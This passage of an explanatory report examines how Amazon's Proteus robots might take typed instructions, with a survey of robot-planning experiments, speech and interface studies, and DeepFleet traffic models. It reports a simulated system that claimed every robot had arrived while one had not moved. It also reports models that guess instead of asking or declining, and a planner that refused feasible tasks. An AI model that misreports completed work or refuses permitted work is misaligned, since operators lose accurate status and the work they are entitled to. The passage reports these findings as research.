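Only the job type, the two places and the reference to a truck come more or less directly from the sentence. Everything else comes from databases and site rules, so most of the work in building such a system may be connecting it to accurate records. Amazon would still have to do that work even with a better language model.

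Existing software may not accept every detail of a request. The delivery tool in OSRF's documentation accepts a start time and a priority but not a deadline. Engineers using that tool would have to translate "before the two o'clock truck" into an early start or a high priority, which would leave out the reason for the hurry.

### Checking the record

Ordinary software then compares the record with fixed rules. *OSDAG* (2026), a scheduling method for teams of robots, writes its rule as a formula. In simplified notation, a task T is valid for a robot r only if

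V(T) = (o ∈ S(r)) ∧ (a ∈ A(r)) ∧ (D ⊆ {1, …, m})

For each task in the plan, the robot must be able to reach the object and perform the action, and every earlier task it depends on must also be in the plan. If a plan fails, the language model has to write a new one.

For door 12, the software would check that none of the three carts is on hold or heavier than the robot's limit, that line 3 has space for them, and that this worker may send goods there. Chae and colleagues reject the whole instruction if any part fails, and never adjust a bad number to the nearest permitted value. This stops the software from carrying out a different request without the user's knowledge. Rejecting the whole instruction may be too strict for carts, since two carts at line 3 are better than none. The software could offer to send two carts, as long as it shows the worker which one is missing and why.

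Such checks can't catch a plausible mistake. If the model writes packing line 8 instead of line 3, and line 8 exists and has space, the record passes. Chae and colleagues found a subtler case, in which the model drops one of two conflicting clauses in an instruction and the checker receives a record with no conflict in it.

Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) saw something similar with 20 simulated robots in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*. Three of their plans sent an extra robot to a pickup that another robot already had, although each assignment was valid under the plan's format. They distinguish four easily confused properties, any one of which a plan can have without the others: whether it is well formed, whether it matches the operator's meaning, whether the robots can physically do it, and whether they finished it.

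### When to ask, and who may overrule whom

Only the worker can say what the request meant, so the system has to check with them at some point. Li and colleagues prompt the model to list any missing details and, when a request is vague, to "make reasonable guesses and confirm." Guessing and confirming suits a warehouse better than asking an open question each time, because every question interrupts a busy worker.

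Some questions are also more useful than others. Suppose a worker wants one of eight equally likely carts. Asking about a color that four of them share halves the possibilities, which gives one bit of information. Asking whether it is C-208 gives only about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer is usually no. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, choose questions by both this measure and how easily a person can answer them. Asking for the cart number would identify the cart immediately, but the worker may have to walk over and read the labels.

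One message could be enough for the door 12 job: "Move C-208, C-211 and C-215, the three carts for packing, to line 3 by 13:10?" Ordinary software should write this message from the job record. If the language model writes it from the original sentence, it may correctly repeat "line 3" even though the record lists line 8. Chae and colleagues likewise suggest showing operators the instruction beside the proposed policy.

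One worker's confirmation does not resolve a conflict with another worker's request. Suppose a colleague asked at 12:30 for C-211 to go to the returns area. Understanding both requests would not tell the software which should take priority, because that depends on the site's rules. The software must at least record who made each request and when. ROS Index's *rmf_api_msgs*, a catalog entry for Open-RMF's message formats, shows that the developers added both fields to the task request in 2023.

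A sensible rule might let a shift manager redirect a cart at any time, while a request from a worker of equal rank would put C-211 on hold and notify both workers. The other two carts could still go. Li and colleagues' format for changing a task's priority contains only the task's label and the new priority. That would be a weakness in a busy warehouse, because software that can't identify the requester can't stop everyone from marking their own job as urgent.

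### Handing the job to the fleet software

After confirmation, the fleet software assigns the job. OSRF's *Tasks in RMF*, for example, describes a dispatcher that invites fleets to bid for a job and awards it by a rule such as lowest cost. Proteus carries one cart at a time, so the door 12 job needs three robots or three trips.

The order a robot receives need not contain any of the worker's words. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a voluntary specification from the German car and machinery industries, defines an order as a list of points and the connections between them, plus any actions to perform. The robot finds its position, follows the route and reports its status. Amazon may use its own format, but it presumably divides the work in a similar way.

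The software should check the record again just before the robot starts, because line 3 may have filled up or closed since 12:40. Chae and colleagues do this with every instruction that has waited in a queue. The software also has to compare the result with the original request. In one of Tuzov and colleagues' simulations, the system reported that all the robots had arrived while one was still at its starting point. An earlier replanning step had removed that robot from the list, so the report was correct only for the remaining robots. Likewise, if C-211 drops out of the door 12 job, a message that the job is complete would be wrong.

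Language processing adds little delay. Chae and colleagues' models took 1.7 to 3.0 seconds per instruction on a workstation with a consumer graphics card, and Li and colleagues measured roughly 2 to 4 seconds for adding a task. These times are short compared with a trip across a warehouse, and the model isn't used once the robot is moving.

### Filling in a form or driving the robot

A different design does away with the job record. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly. According to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, engineers usually start with a vision-language model trained on web data and train it further on robot actions. The result is a policy

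π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ)

where Iₜ stands for the current images, ℓₜ for the instruction, qₜ for the state of the robot's own body, and Aₜ for the next short series of actions.

The main strength of these models is that nobody has to list every situation in advance. Kadam and Parsa describe one, π₀.₅, that carried out long cleaning tasks in homes that were not in its training data. Amazon's command about the yellow tote calls for this kind of ability because the tote could hold a sock, a jar and a phone charger, and no form has fields for how to grip each of them.

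Moving a cart requires much less, and the original Proteus already does it with conventional software. A learned model would have to match that software's reliability before it offered any benefit. Kadam and Parsa report that some of these models scored above 90% on a standard simulated test, then fell to zero when testers moved the objects slightly. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a safety layer for such models, points out that most have no explicit mechanism for enforcing physical limits and may move erratically in unfamiliar situations.

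Large vision-language-action models are also slow, producing new output only a few times per second, usually on a desktop or data-center graphics processor. At three updates per second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels half a meter between them. Engineers can keep the motion smooth by having the model plan several actions at once, but the robot is then acting on an older image. The safety layer would still have to stop the robot for people.

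A camera also can't show when the truck leaves or who has already claimed C-211. The warehouse's records contain that information, and a model that fills in a form can use them before anything moves. The worker can read the form, and an engineer can later find out whether a mistake came from the language model, the cart data or the navigation. These are strong reasons to prefer the first design for a cart carrier.

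Its main weakness is that it handles only the jobs its designers provided for. A request such as "Shift that cart over a bit so I can get past" has no named destination, and engineers would have to add a new job type for it.

The two approaches can be combined. Kadam and Parsa describe Mobility VLA, in which a vision-language model finds the requested place in a video tour of the building and a conventional controller drives there. Proteus could use a similar method to find "the cart beside the yellow pillar" and still rely on ordinary navigation to reach it. Amazon's 2025 description is consistent with this arrangement but doesn't confirm it.

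### How small errors add up

Even if each stage is quite accurate, the whole system can still make a noticeable number of mistakes. *SmartIntent* (2026), a paper on a system for controlling buildings in plain language, lists several places where errors can enter, including the output format, the choice of device, the action, the numbers and the decision to ask for clarification. A system for moving carts can go wrong in much the same places.

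Suppose four stages each succeed 98% of the time: identifying the intent, matching the carts and places, working out the deadline, and deciding whether to ask. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

0.98⁴ ≈ 0.922

or about 92%. A site that handled 500 requests a day would get about 39 wrong job records. To reach 99% overall, each stage would have to be right about 99.75% of the time.

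Errors are not always independent, because a badly written request may confuse several stages at once. If the errors all fell on the same requests, the system would still get 98% right, compared with exactly 92% if they never overlapped. Independent errors therefore give close to the worst result.

Checks and confirmations reduce the number of wrong jobs that reach a robot. If they caught 80% of the 39 bad records, about eight a day would remain. But a worker who has approved 50 correct messages in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. A second language model could also review each record, and *SmartIntent* combines such a review with fixed rules. The second model helps only when it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. If both take "before the two o'clock truck" to mean that the carts can arrive at 13:55, the second model will approve the first one's error, and the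 goods will miss the truck.

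## Experiments with robots that take instructions in words

Amazon has published no test results for the new Proteus, so research on other robots is the best guide to its likely abilities. No published experiment seems to match its job exactly, but several recent ones cover parts of it.

### SayCan, a robot in a kitchen

SayCan was an early attempt to let a language model direct a real robot. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a wheeled robot with one arm a list of short skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. When someone made a request, the system scored each skill by multiplying two probabilities:

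score = p(skill is a useful next step | request) × p(skill will succeed | current situation)

A language model supplied the first probability, and a network trained by trial and error supplied the second. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "find a sponge" 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The system then scores the skills again and repeats the process until "done" scores highest.

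Ahn and colleagues tested their robot system on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, the system chose the right steps for 84% of them and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The language model caused about two thirds of the errors. On long tasks it often stopped too early, for example after fetching one of two objects, and it struggled with requests such as one for a snack "that isn't an apple".

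These planning scores are out of date, because language models have improved greatly since 2022. Even then, Ahn and colleagues nearly halved the planning errors by using a better model. Many newer systems check a whole plan from the language model before the robot moves, while others use a single model to control the movements directly. In *Language-Forcing* (2026), a humanoid robot controlled by one such model carried a box, moved a clothes rack and did three other jobs on command. It succeeded in 71% of 150 trials, compared with 53% for the same model without the paper's new training method.

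### Five experiments closer to the job

In *Quadrupped-Legged Robot Movement Plan Generation using Large Language Model* (2025) and *Embodied-Navigator* (2026), real robots were sent to places that people described in words. *PIP-LLM* and a study by Tuzov and colleagues used language models to plan for teams of simulated robots. *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model agent that already works in Amazon's warehouses, but the agent follows operating procedures and doesn't take commands for robots.

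| Study | Robots and tasks | Success and comparison | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quadrupped-Legged Robot Movement Plan Generation using Large Language Model* | One legged robot; 40 short trips to named places | 100% within a room, 96% between nearby rooms | One trip between rooms |
| *Embodied-Navigator* | One real robot; 20 instructions, 100 trials | 60%, against 49% and 53% for two other systems | Missed goals, timeouts and emergency stops all counted |
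| *PIP-LLM* | 12 robots in a simulated warehouse; 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 94% on average; three other planners managed only the easiest task | Mostly misspelled names |
| Tuzov and colleagues | 20 simulated robots; 44 test commands, five attempts each | 70% to 93% of freely written plans passed the checks, depending on the model; scripted control served as a comparison in separate runs | Mostly badly structured plans and faulty formations |
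| Liu and colleagues | Amazon's warehouse software; 410 real inventory tickets | 94% agreement with experts | In a related task, errors that built up from step to step |

The gap in success rates between the two real robots is probably due largely to how they find their destinations. The legged robot's language model chooses from a list of named places, as the new Proteus's presumably will. In one test, a user wrote in Indonesian that they wanted to get something from the lab cabinet and then solder it. The model sent the robot to the cabinet and then to the soldering table, which the user hadn't mentioned. The robot in *Embodied-Navigator* relies more on interpreting what it sees along the way. Its trials also included outdoor routes, and the researchers never repeated a failed trial, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

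In *PIP-LLM*, each command describes how many of each product should end up on a shelf, and the software works out the moves. In the eight tasks without deliberate misspellings, 79 of 80 runs succeeded. In the two with misspellings, only 15 of 20 did, because the model, GPT-4o, sometimes treated "prodcut3" as a new product. These errors are relevant to Amazon because many warehouse employees write in a second language. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably do better. Ordinary software could also catch the mistake by checking whether a product with that name exists.

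These experiments also support leaving some of the work to software other than the language model. *PIP-LLM* reports that removing the steps that check a plan and send errors back to the model cut the success rate from 93% to 68% on simple household tasks, and from 87% to 43% on tasks for robots with different skills. When the language model, rather than an optimization program, assigned the robots, the success rate stayed the same, but the robots' average travel rose by 23% to 35%.

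Coordination gets harder as robots depend more on each other. In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), a language model directing two scouts and two carriers in real time never completed the job because it couldn't keep the carriers synchronized. In *LLMind 2.0* (2025), a central model that wrote the code for every robot in a warehouse search task failed more often as the team grew. Amazon already coordinates its robots with fleet software, so the new Proteus may not need a language model for this.

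Tuzov and colleagues' results show how much a success rate can depend on the test. One model passed 87% of the time when it wrote its plans freely and 19% when the software forced them into a fixed format, although some other models did slightly better with the fixed format. The checks were also incomplete, and in one case confirmed that a plan had the right number of destinations but not that the destinations were correct.

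All 18 selected runs of the full simulations completed their tasks, but they don't give a success rate because two of them replaced earlier runs that had stalled with one task in five unfinished. On the smaller of two missions, the robots averaged 204 simulated seconds under scripted control, compared with 252 and 260 under two language models. The language models may have assigned robots less efficiently, but the runs also differed in other ways.

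*Eluna* is the closest evidence to Amazon's own buildings. It describes an agent that follows written procedures, for example to diagnose problems with robotic conveyors or to process inventory tickets. Processing a ticket can end in an order to pick physical items. A standard model fast enough for the conveyor task did badly on it because mistakes at one step carried over to the next. Liu and colleagues greatly improved the model by training it on corrected examples. They also found that a model did better when given only the part of the procedure it needed.

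Amazon therefore has staff who know how to connect language models to live warehouse data and make them follow rules, which is a large part of what the new Proteus needs. But at a site with 500 requests a day, 94% agreement would mean handling 30 of them differently than the experts would.

### When a request is unclear or impossible

Robots succeed less often when people leave out details. On household tasks, *PIP-LLM* succeeded with 93% of simple requests but only 68% of vague ones, such as a remark that it is very bright and "we do not need light". *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) had a similar drop, from 95% to 60%.

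Many models guess what a person meant instead of asking. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave six vision-language models 1,250 images and 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline. Some instructions referred to an object that wasn't there, some could have meant several objects, and others were physically impossible. The models held back or asked for clarification on only 9% to 39% of the instructions. On average, they held back 41% of the time when the object was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fit the description, because they usually picked one. This would be a serious weakness in a warehouse, where many of the carts in a row fit the same description.

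Scores rose sharply when Yeke and colleagues told a model that it could decline and showed it examples. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, one of the six, went from 18% to 94%, and GPT 5.4 Mini, a smaller version of another of the six, went from 15% to 89%. More reasoning lowered scores in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, perhaps because it gave the models more chance to invent a workaround. Newer models have since overtaken all six. The test contained only instructions that a robot should question, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often the more cautious models would bother workers with needless questions.

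*A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) examines 12 of the worst plans from its best system. In some, the system refused a task that was possible. In three others, it missed a physical limit, such as a bag too small for a laptop. In five, it asked a sensible question, such as which of two keyboards the user meant, but the simulated user replied "don't know", and the system guessed after three rounds.

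The researchers blamed these five failures mainly on their simulated user, since a real person would know the answer. But a warehouse worker may send a request and walk away before the question arrives. The safest rule is probably to leave the cart where it is until someone answers.

Sometimes the request is clear but the worker is wrong about where the cart is. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven tries. In the paper's own experiments, simulated agents had to look for objects in particular rooms. Half the objects were missing, and the agents were supposed to search properly before reporting this, but many gave up too soon.

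The best method scored 6.1 out of 100, which is poor. The score multiplies together whether the agent reached the room, whether its verdict was right, how much of the room it saw and how efficiently it searched, so the verdict may have been right more than 6.1% of the time.

Warehouse records should make both problems easier for Proteus to handle. A lookup can show that several carts match the instruction, or that the cart has already left door 12, even if the language model fails to detect the problem.

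### Speech, noise and accents

Amazon described typed prompts, so speech recognition matters only if it adds a microphone or employees dictate their requests. The main difficulty would be the loudness of the voice relative to the background, which engineers express as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

*The Talking Robot* (2026) tested Whisper, a speech recognizer from OpenAI, on synthetic speech with artificial noise. Whisper got 0.1% of characters wrong without noise, 7.6% when the speech was 5 dB stronger than the noise, and 35.8% when the two were equally strong (0 dB). The example request about the carts at door 12 has about 70 characters, so these rates would mean about five wrong characters at 5 dB and 25 at 0 dB. A language model can often repair a garbled word from its context, but it is much less likely to correct a wrong door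 number if a door with that number exists.

Some other tests had better results. In *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026), a robot about one meter from the speaker got 7.2% of characters wrong with loud simulated noise and 6.7% without it, but only one person spoke. *A Synergistic Framework of Nonlinear Acoustic Computing and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports accuracy above 96% in industrial and traffic noise. *Lend me an Ear* (2026) suggests that speech recognition may work less well in factories, because software that removes noise also works less well when the noise is strong.

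Microphone distance probably explains some of this disagreement. In open space, a voice is about 20 dB stronger at 10 cm than at 1 m, so a headset could make speech usable in a hall where a microphone on the robot would fail.

There is much less evidence on accents. In *Voice control interface for surgical robot assistants* (2024), two non-native English speakers repeated seven commands 30 times each into a noise-canceling headset, and the system recognized most of them well. The system in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) recognized 98% of commands from three people and made mistakes only on longer instructions with several steps. Five speakers are far too few to represent the accents in Amazon's European warehouses.

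Ahn and colleagues found that SayCan planned almost as well from written instructions in Chinese, French or Spanish as from English ones, although they had not designed it for other languages.

### Typing a sentence or pressing a button

A robot that takes written instructions is useful only if writing them is worth the effort. Researchers have compared chatbots with dashboards more often than typed robot commands with buttons. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people use both a chatbot and a dashboard to answer questions about a simulated factory. Participants liked getting an answer in "one shot" when they knew what to ask. But some had to rephrase their questions, and others asked again to see whether the answer would change. Several trusted the dashboard more because they could see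 the underlying figures. Most participants had a computer science background, so they were probably better than average at writing prompts.

*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes earlier research in which conversational interfaces were easier to learn but lost some of their appeal as people got used to a graphical one. Warehouse employees who send carts along the same routes every day would soon get used to a graphical interface too.

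A button can also start a complicated job. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), 20 people controlled a robot arm and rated their workload from 0 to 100. The average was 52 with a joystick, 43 with a touchscreen and 31 when one click started an autonomous mode. The autonomous mode reduced workload without using language. Proteus already drives itself, so Amazon could offer the same benefit with a well-designed screen.

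In *EduSim-LLM* (2026), written commands were quicker than manual control of simulated robots. That comparison has limited relevance to Proteus, because nobody has to steer it by hand.

Conversation can also be slow. All 20 participants in *GenComUI* (2025) managed to explain tasks to a robot by voice, but they typically needed 11 exchanges and five to seven minutes. Moving a cart should take much less explanation. Someone who types 200 characters a minute would need about 21 seconds to type the door 12 request, plus a few seconds to confirm it. Choosing a door and a packing line from two lists might take five seconds.

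Plain language is more likely to save time on unusual requests that have no on-screen button, such as moving every cart except the two with damaged loads. Amazon could sensibly offer both plain-language and on-screen controls.

### Nomagic's picking arms

Evidence from robots in live operation is rare. In July, Kahn (2026) reported in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* that Nomagic, a warehouse robotics company based in Poland and the United States, had deployed a vision-language-action model with paying customers. The first customer was Brack.Alltron, a large Swiss online retailer.

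Nomagic's robots there are arms that pick and pack goods. The company used the model for common situations in which an arm gets stuck and needs a person's help, and said that the rate at which this happened had roughly halved. This is Nomagic's own figure, and without the starting rate it is hard to know how often the arms still need help.

Nomagic conceded that the model does not reach 99.9% success on its own. Older, conventional software catches its errors and enforces safety. Markus Wulfmeier, the company's chief scientist, said that training in simulation and from human demonstrations can get a model to about 80% success on a fairly wide range of tasks, which he considers practically useless in a real warehouse. If a person has to step in even once an hour, the savings from automation often disappear.

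The success rate a robot needs depends on how often it acts. An arm that made 600 picks an hour at 99.9% would need help every 100 minutes. A cart carrier that made 12 trips an hour would need help once in 83 hours at that rate, and about once an hour at 92%. The new Proteus could therefore be useful at a success rate that would rule out a picking arm, as long as someone notices each failure, because a cart that arrives at the wrong packing line without warning can cause far more trouble than one that stops and signals for help.

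### From the laboratory to a busy site

SayCan was tested in a mock kitchen and a real one, which provides a small test of how well laboratory results carry over. Correct planning was 3 percentage points lower in the real kitchen, and successful execution was 14 points lower. If the same pattern holds for carts, performance should drop less between Amazon's laboratory and a real building for a language system than for a new way of moving. This is encouraging for Amazon because the original Proteus already moves carts every day, at least on docks.

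Small tests provide little information about rare errors. The legged robot completed all 15 of its trips within one room, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. To show that fewer than one request in 1,000 fails, engineers would need about 3,000 requests in a row without a failure. A site with 500 requests a day would produce that many requests in six days, but someone would have to check every result, including trips that the robot reported as successful.

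Laboratory tests also leave out much of what makes a warehouse difficult, such as outdated records and conflicting requests. In Tuzov and colleagues' tests, the simulator supplied the robots' exact positions. People tend to shorten their messages as they get used to a system, so after a month the door 12 request might be just "12 to 3".

Amazon could test much of this without having a robot move a cart. It could ask employees at a European site to type their requests for a few weeks, then compare the software's job records with where the employees took the carts.

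## Priority, route and timing: models of whole robot fleets

Even a correct job record may not specify which robot should take the job, when it should go or what route it should follow. Fleet software makes most of these decisions, because the best choice for one robot depends on where the others are and what they have to do.

### Two robots and two carts

Suppose two carts are waiting. Robot 1 needs 40 seconds to reach cart A and 50 seconds to reach cart B. Robot 2 needs 45 seconds to reach A and 90 seconds to reach B. If robot 1 goes to its nearest cart, A, and robot 2 takes B, the two trips take 40 + 90 = 130 seconds in total. If robot 1 takes B and robot 2 takes A, the total is 50 + 45 = 95 seconds. Robot 1 drives 10 seconds longer, but robot 2 saves 45 seconds, which robot 1's own sensors could not detect.

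A deadline can change which plan is better. Suppose a robot has to reach cart A within 42 seconds for its parcels to catch their truck. Only robot 1 can do that, so the software has to choose the 130-second plan, which adds 35 seconds of driving. If cart B is the urgent one, with a 60-second limit, the 95-second plan already meets the deadline.

Priority can also be a matter of degree. The software can multiply the time to reach each cart by a weight and choose the plan with the lowest sum. If cart B has a weight of 1 and cart A a weight of w, the nearest-cart plan totals 40w + 90 and the swap totals 45w + 50. The two are equal at w = 8, so robot 1 should take cart A only if that cart matters more than eight times as much as cart B. Somebody has to choose these weights, and Amazon has not said how it will rank one employee's request against another's.

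There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair 20 robots with 20 carts, but standard methods can quickly find the one with the lowest total travel time without trying them all. These methods require fixed travel times, though, and travel times on a busy floor vary with traffic. A 40-second trip may take 60 seconds if ten other robots are using the same aisle, and which aisles they use depends on the pairings.

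Reasonable rules can therefore backfire. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) simulated up to 100 robots that collected goods and took them to packing stations. Serving jobs in order of arrival, which workers might consider the fairest rule, sent the robots back and forth and completed fewer jobs than sending each robot to the nearest one. But the nearest-job rule caused crowding around the packing stations, because robots that had just unloaded there kept choosing jobs close by. Giving each empty robot a random first job raised the number of completed jobs by at least 10% on the largest layout with 100 robots, even though many of them had farther to drive.

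### Paths that don't collide

Once each robot has a job, the software has to find routes that don't conflict. Researchers call this multi-agent path finding. They usually represent the floor as a graph, a set of locations connected by possible moves, and divide time into steps. At each step, a robot moves to a neighboring location or waits. Two robots cannot occupy the same location at the same time or swap neighboring locations in a single step.

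At each step, a robot on a square grid can move in one of four directions or wait. With five options each, ten robots have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible combinations for a single step. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every instance as the problem grows. According to MIT's *New AI model could streamline operations in a robotic warehouse* (2024), even the best path-finding algorithms struggled to keep up with a warehouse of 800 robots.

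Bad plans lead to congestion, where robots queue and arrive late, or deadlock, where they stop altogether. Two robots deadlock if they meet head-on in an aisle one robot wide, because neither can go on until the other backs out. Four robots at a crossing can also deadlock if each is waiting to move into the next one's place. A company may have to shut a whole warehouse for hours to clear a jam by hand, according to MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*. Amazon reduces the risk with one-way traffic. On its fulfillment and sorting floors, "virtual streets" fix the direction in which robots can travel, according to Amazon Cloud, the company's cloud site in China.

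The simplest search method is prioritized planning. The software ranks the robots and plans their paths in that order, treating each planned path as reserved. This is fast, but it can fail, for example when the first robot's path ends at the mouth of an aisle and traps a lower-ranked robot inside. The ranking determines right of way, which is different from a job's urgency, although software can use one to set the other.

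Conflict-based search starts by planning each robot's path as if it were alone. If robots 1 and 2 would both be at a crossing at step 7, the software creates two versions of the plan, each keeping a different robot out of the crossing at that step. It replans only that robot's path in each version, continues with the shorter plan and repeats the process at the next conflict. Given enough time, this finds the best plan, but 20 conflicts can produce about a million versions.

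Warehouse software seldom has enough time to resolve every collision in advance, because new jobs keep arriving. Researchers at the University of Southern California and Amazon Robotics therefore proposed resolving collisions only over the first few steps and then replanning, Supply Chain Dive reported. This keeps robots busy but can lead them into a deadlock just beyond those steps. LaCAM, a newer method, searches through arrangements of the whole fleet. Given enough time, it will either find a workable plan or prove that none exists.

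*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), by Han Zheng and colleagues at MIT and the warehouse automation company Symbotic, keeps prioritized planning but trains a neural network to rank the robots. The network learns by trial and error to favor robots that are about to get stuck. MIT News reports that the system delivered about 25% more packages per robot in simulated warehouses than the methods it was compared with, but that it is still far from real use. Symbotic funded the research.

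Amazon had tried predicting robot traffic before DeepFleet, which takes the idea much further. Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* describes a path planner that planned each robot's route without considering the others, because planning for all of them together would have taken too long. The researchers trained a neural network to forecast delays across the floor over the next minute and gave the forecasts to the planner. In simulations of sorting centers, throughput rose by 4.4%.

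### DeepFleet's four models

DeepFleet is a set of AI models that Amazon Robotics trained on records of its robots' movements and described in *DEEPFLEET* (August 2025). The models use a floor's recent history to forecast what every robot on it will do next. A trained model can produce a forecast quickly. Amazon wrote the robots' software, so it could in principle simulate them instead, but simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*.

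The researchers represent a floor as a directed graph, so a connection can allow travel in only one direction. Each robot has a position, a heading, a goal and a load status. It can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The training data come from storage floors, where robots carry shelves of goods to workers, and sorting floors, where they carry single packages to chutes.

The four models differ mainly in how much of the floor each one takes in and in what form:

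- The robot-centric model predicts one robot's next action from its last five states and actions, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor locations and the 100 nearest objects. It runs for all the robots in parallel. Ordinary software then applies the predicted actions one robot at a time, and a robot waits if another has already reserved the place it was going to enter.
- The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's next action, but it can draw on every other robot and the entire floor.
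- The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is a pixel, and predicts the next picture, much as a video model would.
- The graph-floor model keeps the floor as a graph and passes information between neighboring locations, with a further mechanism for effects at longer range.

The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that they had left out of training. Starting from real situations, each model forecast the next 60 seconds step by step, feeding each prediction into the next. The researchers then compared the forecasts with what the robots had done.

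One of their measures is congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose to other robots:

congestion delay = (actual time − free-flow time) / actual time

Free-flow time is how long a trip would take if robots could pass through each other. If a trip takes 50 seconds and its free-flow time is 40 seconds, the congestion delay is (50 − 40) / 50 = 20%. The researchers then calculated each model's forecast error as a percentage of the true congestion delay.

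The other measures compare the predicted and actual movements after stretching or compressing them in time to get the best match, so a prediction that has a robot taking the right path slightly late adds little error. Lower is better in every error column. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (m) | State error | Load and unload timing error | Congestion delay error |
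|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | About 5 million | 8.68 | 0.11 | 14.91 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | About 700,000 | 16.11 | 0.23 | 6.53 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | About 3 million | 25.02 | 1.58 | 48.29 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | About 2 million | 10.75 | 0.75 | 21.35 | 14.22% |

If the true congestion delay was 20%, a 3.4% error means the robot-centric model forecast about 19.3% or 20.7%, which is impressive for a forecast one minute ahead. The image-floor model's error would mean a forecast of about 57%, and its forecasts also showed robots jumping large distances from one second to the next.

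A position error of almost 9 meters is far too large for steering one robot around another. It matters less for forecasting crowds, since a model can confuse two robots in the same queue and still predict the queue's location correctly.

### Why the smaller model did better

The robot-centric model performed best on three of the four measures with about a ninth as many parameters as the two largest models. The researchers' explanation is that giving every robot a view of the whole floor wastes parameters, because what a robot does next depends mostly on what is directly around it. A jam at the far end of the building reaches it through the robots in between, and a model that repeats local predictions second by second can reproduce that spread without processing the whole floor at once.

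The design also makes good use of its data by describing surroundings relative to each robot, so what it learns about a turn in one corner applies in every other corner. The image-floor model, by contrast, has to learn about interactions between single pixels with a technique developed for recognizing larger shapes.

However, the robot-centric model trained on about seven times as many robot-hours as the robot-floor model, which may account for part of its lead. Amazon's researchers also sized the models to fit their available hardware, and acknowledge that the differences in size make direct comparison difficult. The evidence against the image-floor model is stronger, because it had more data than either the robot-floor or the graph-floor model and still did worst on everything.

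The robot-floor model was much better at predicting when robots load and unload, which may be the most useful thing to know for a request with a deadline. But all four models were tested over only one minute, and the example job at door 12 comes in at 12:40 with a deadline of 13:10. A one-minute forecast could help a robot avoid a crowded aisle but couldn't show whether the carts would be on time.

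The results also compare the four models only with one another. Comparing them with a simple forecast, such as one that assumes each robot follows its shortest path at its usual speed, would have shown how much the training improves the predictions. In further experiments, the robot-centric and graph-floor models improved with more data and parameters, so later versions are probably better than those in the table.

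### Amazon's figure of 10%

Amazon had announced DeepFleet several weeks before the paper. On June 30, Field Technologies Online published the company's statement that the model "will improve robot fleet travel efficiency by 10%" (*Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet*, 2025). Digital Commerce 360 (2025) called this an estimate. By mid-August, Durham (2025) was describing the gain in the present tense, writing in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* that DeepFleet "can already help assign tasks" and route robots around congestion, raising the efficiency of Amazon's robot deployments by 10%.

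*DEEPFLEET* does not test this, because it measures only how well the models predict traffic. A good forecast saves time only when other software uses it to change a route or an assignment, and the paper describes such uses as future work. Even the longer version of Durham's article, which Amazon Science published, ends by calling the assignment of robots to tasks a "longer-term goal", which is hard to reconcile with its opening.

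Amazon also hasn't explained what the 10% figure compares. Its announcement refers to both travel efficiency and travel time, which differ slightly because cutting travel time by 10% allows about 11% more trips in the same driving time. The company didn't say how many sites the figure covers, which software DeepFleet replaced, or whether anyone had measured the gain in a working warehouse.

The definition of congestion delay gives a rough check. If robots make the same trips as before, better traffic management can save at most the time they now lose to congestion. With a delay of 20%, cutting a 50-second trip by 10% means removing half of its 10 seconds of delay, which would be a very good result. With a delay of 8%, even perfect traffic management would save only 8%, and the rest of the 10% would have to come from better assignments that shorten trips. Amazon's paper gives the error in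 each model's forecast of congestion delay, but not the delay itself.

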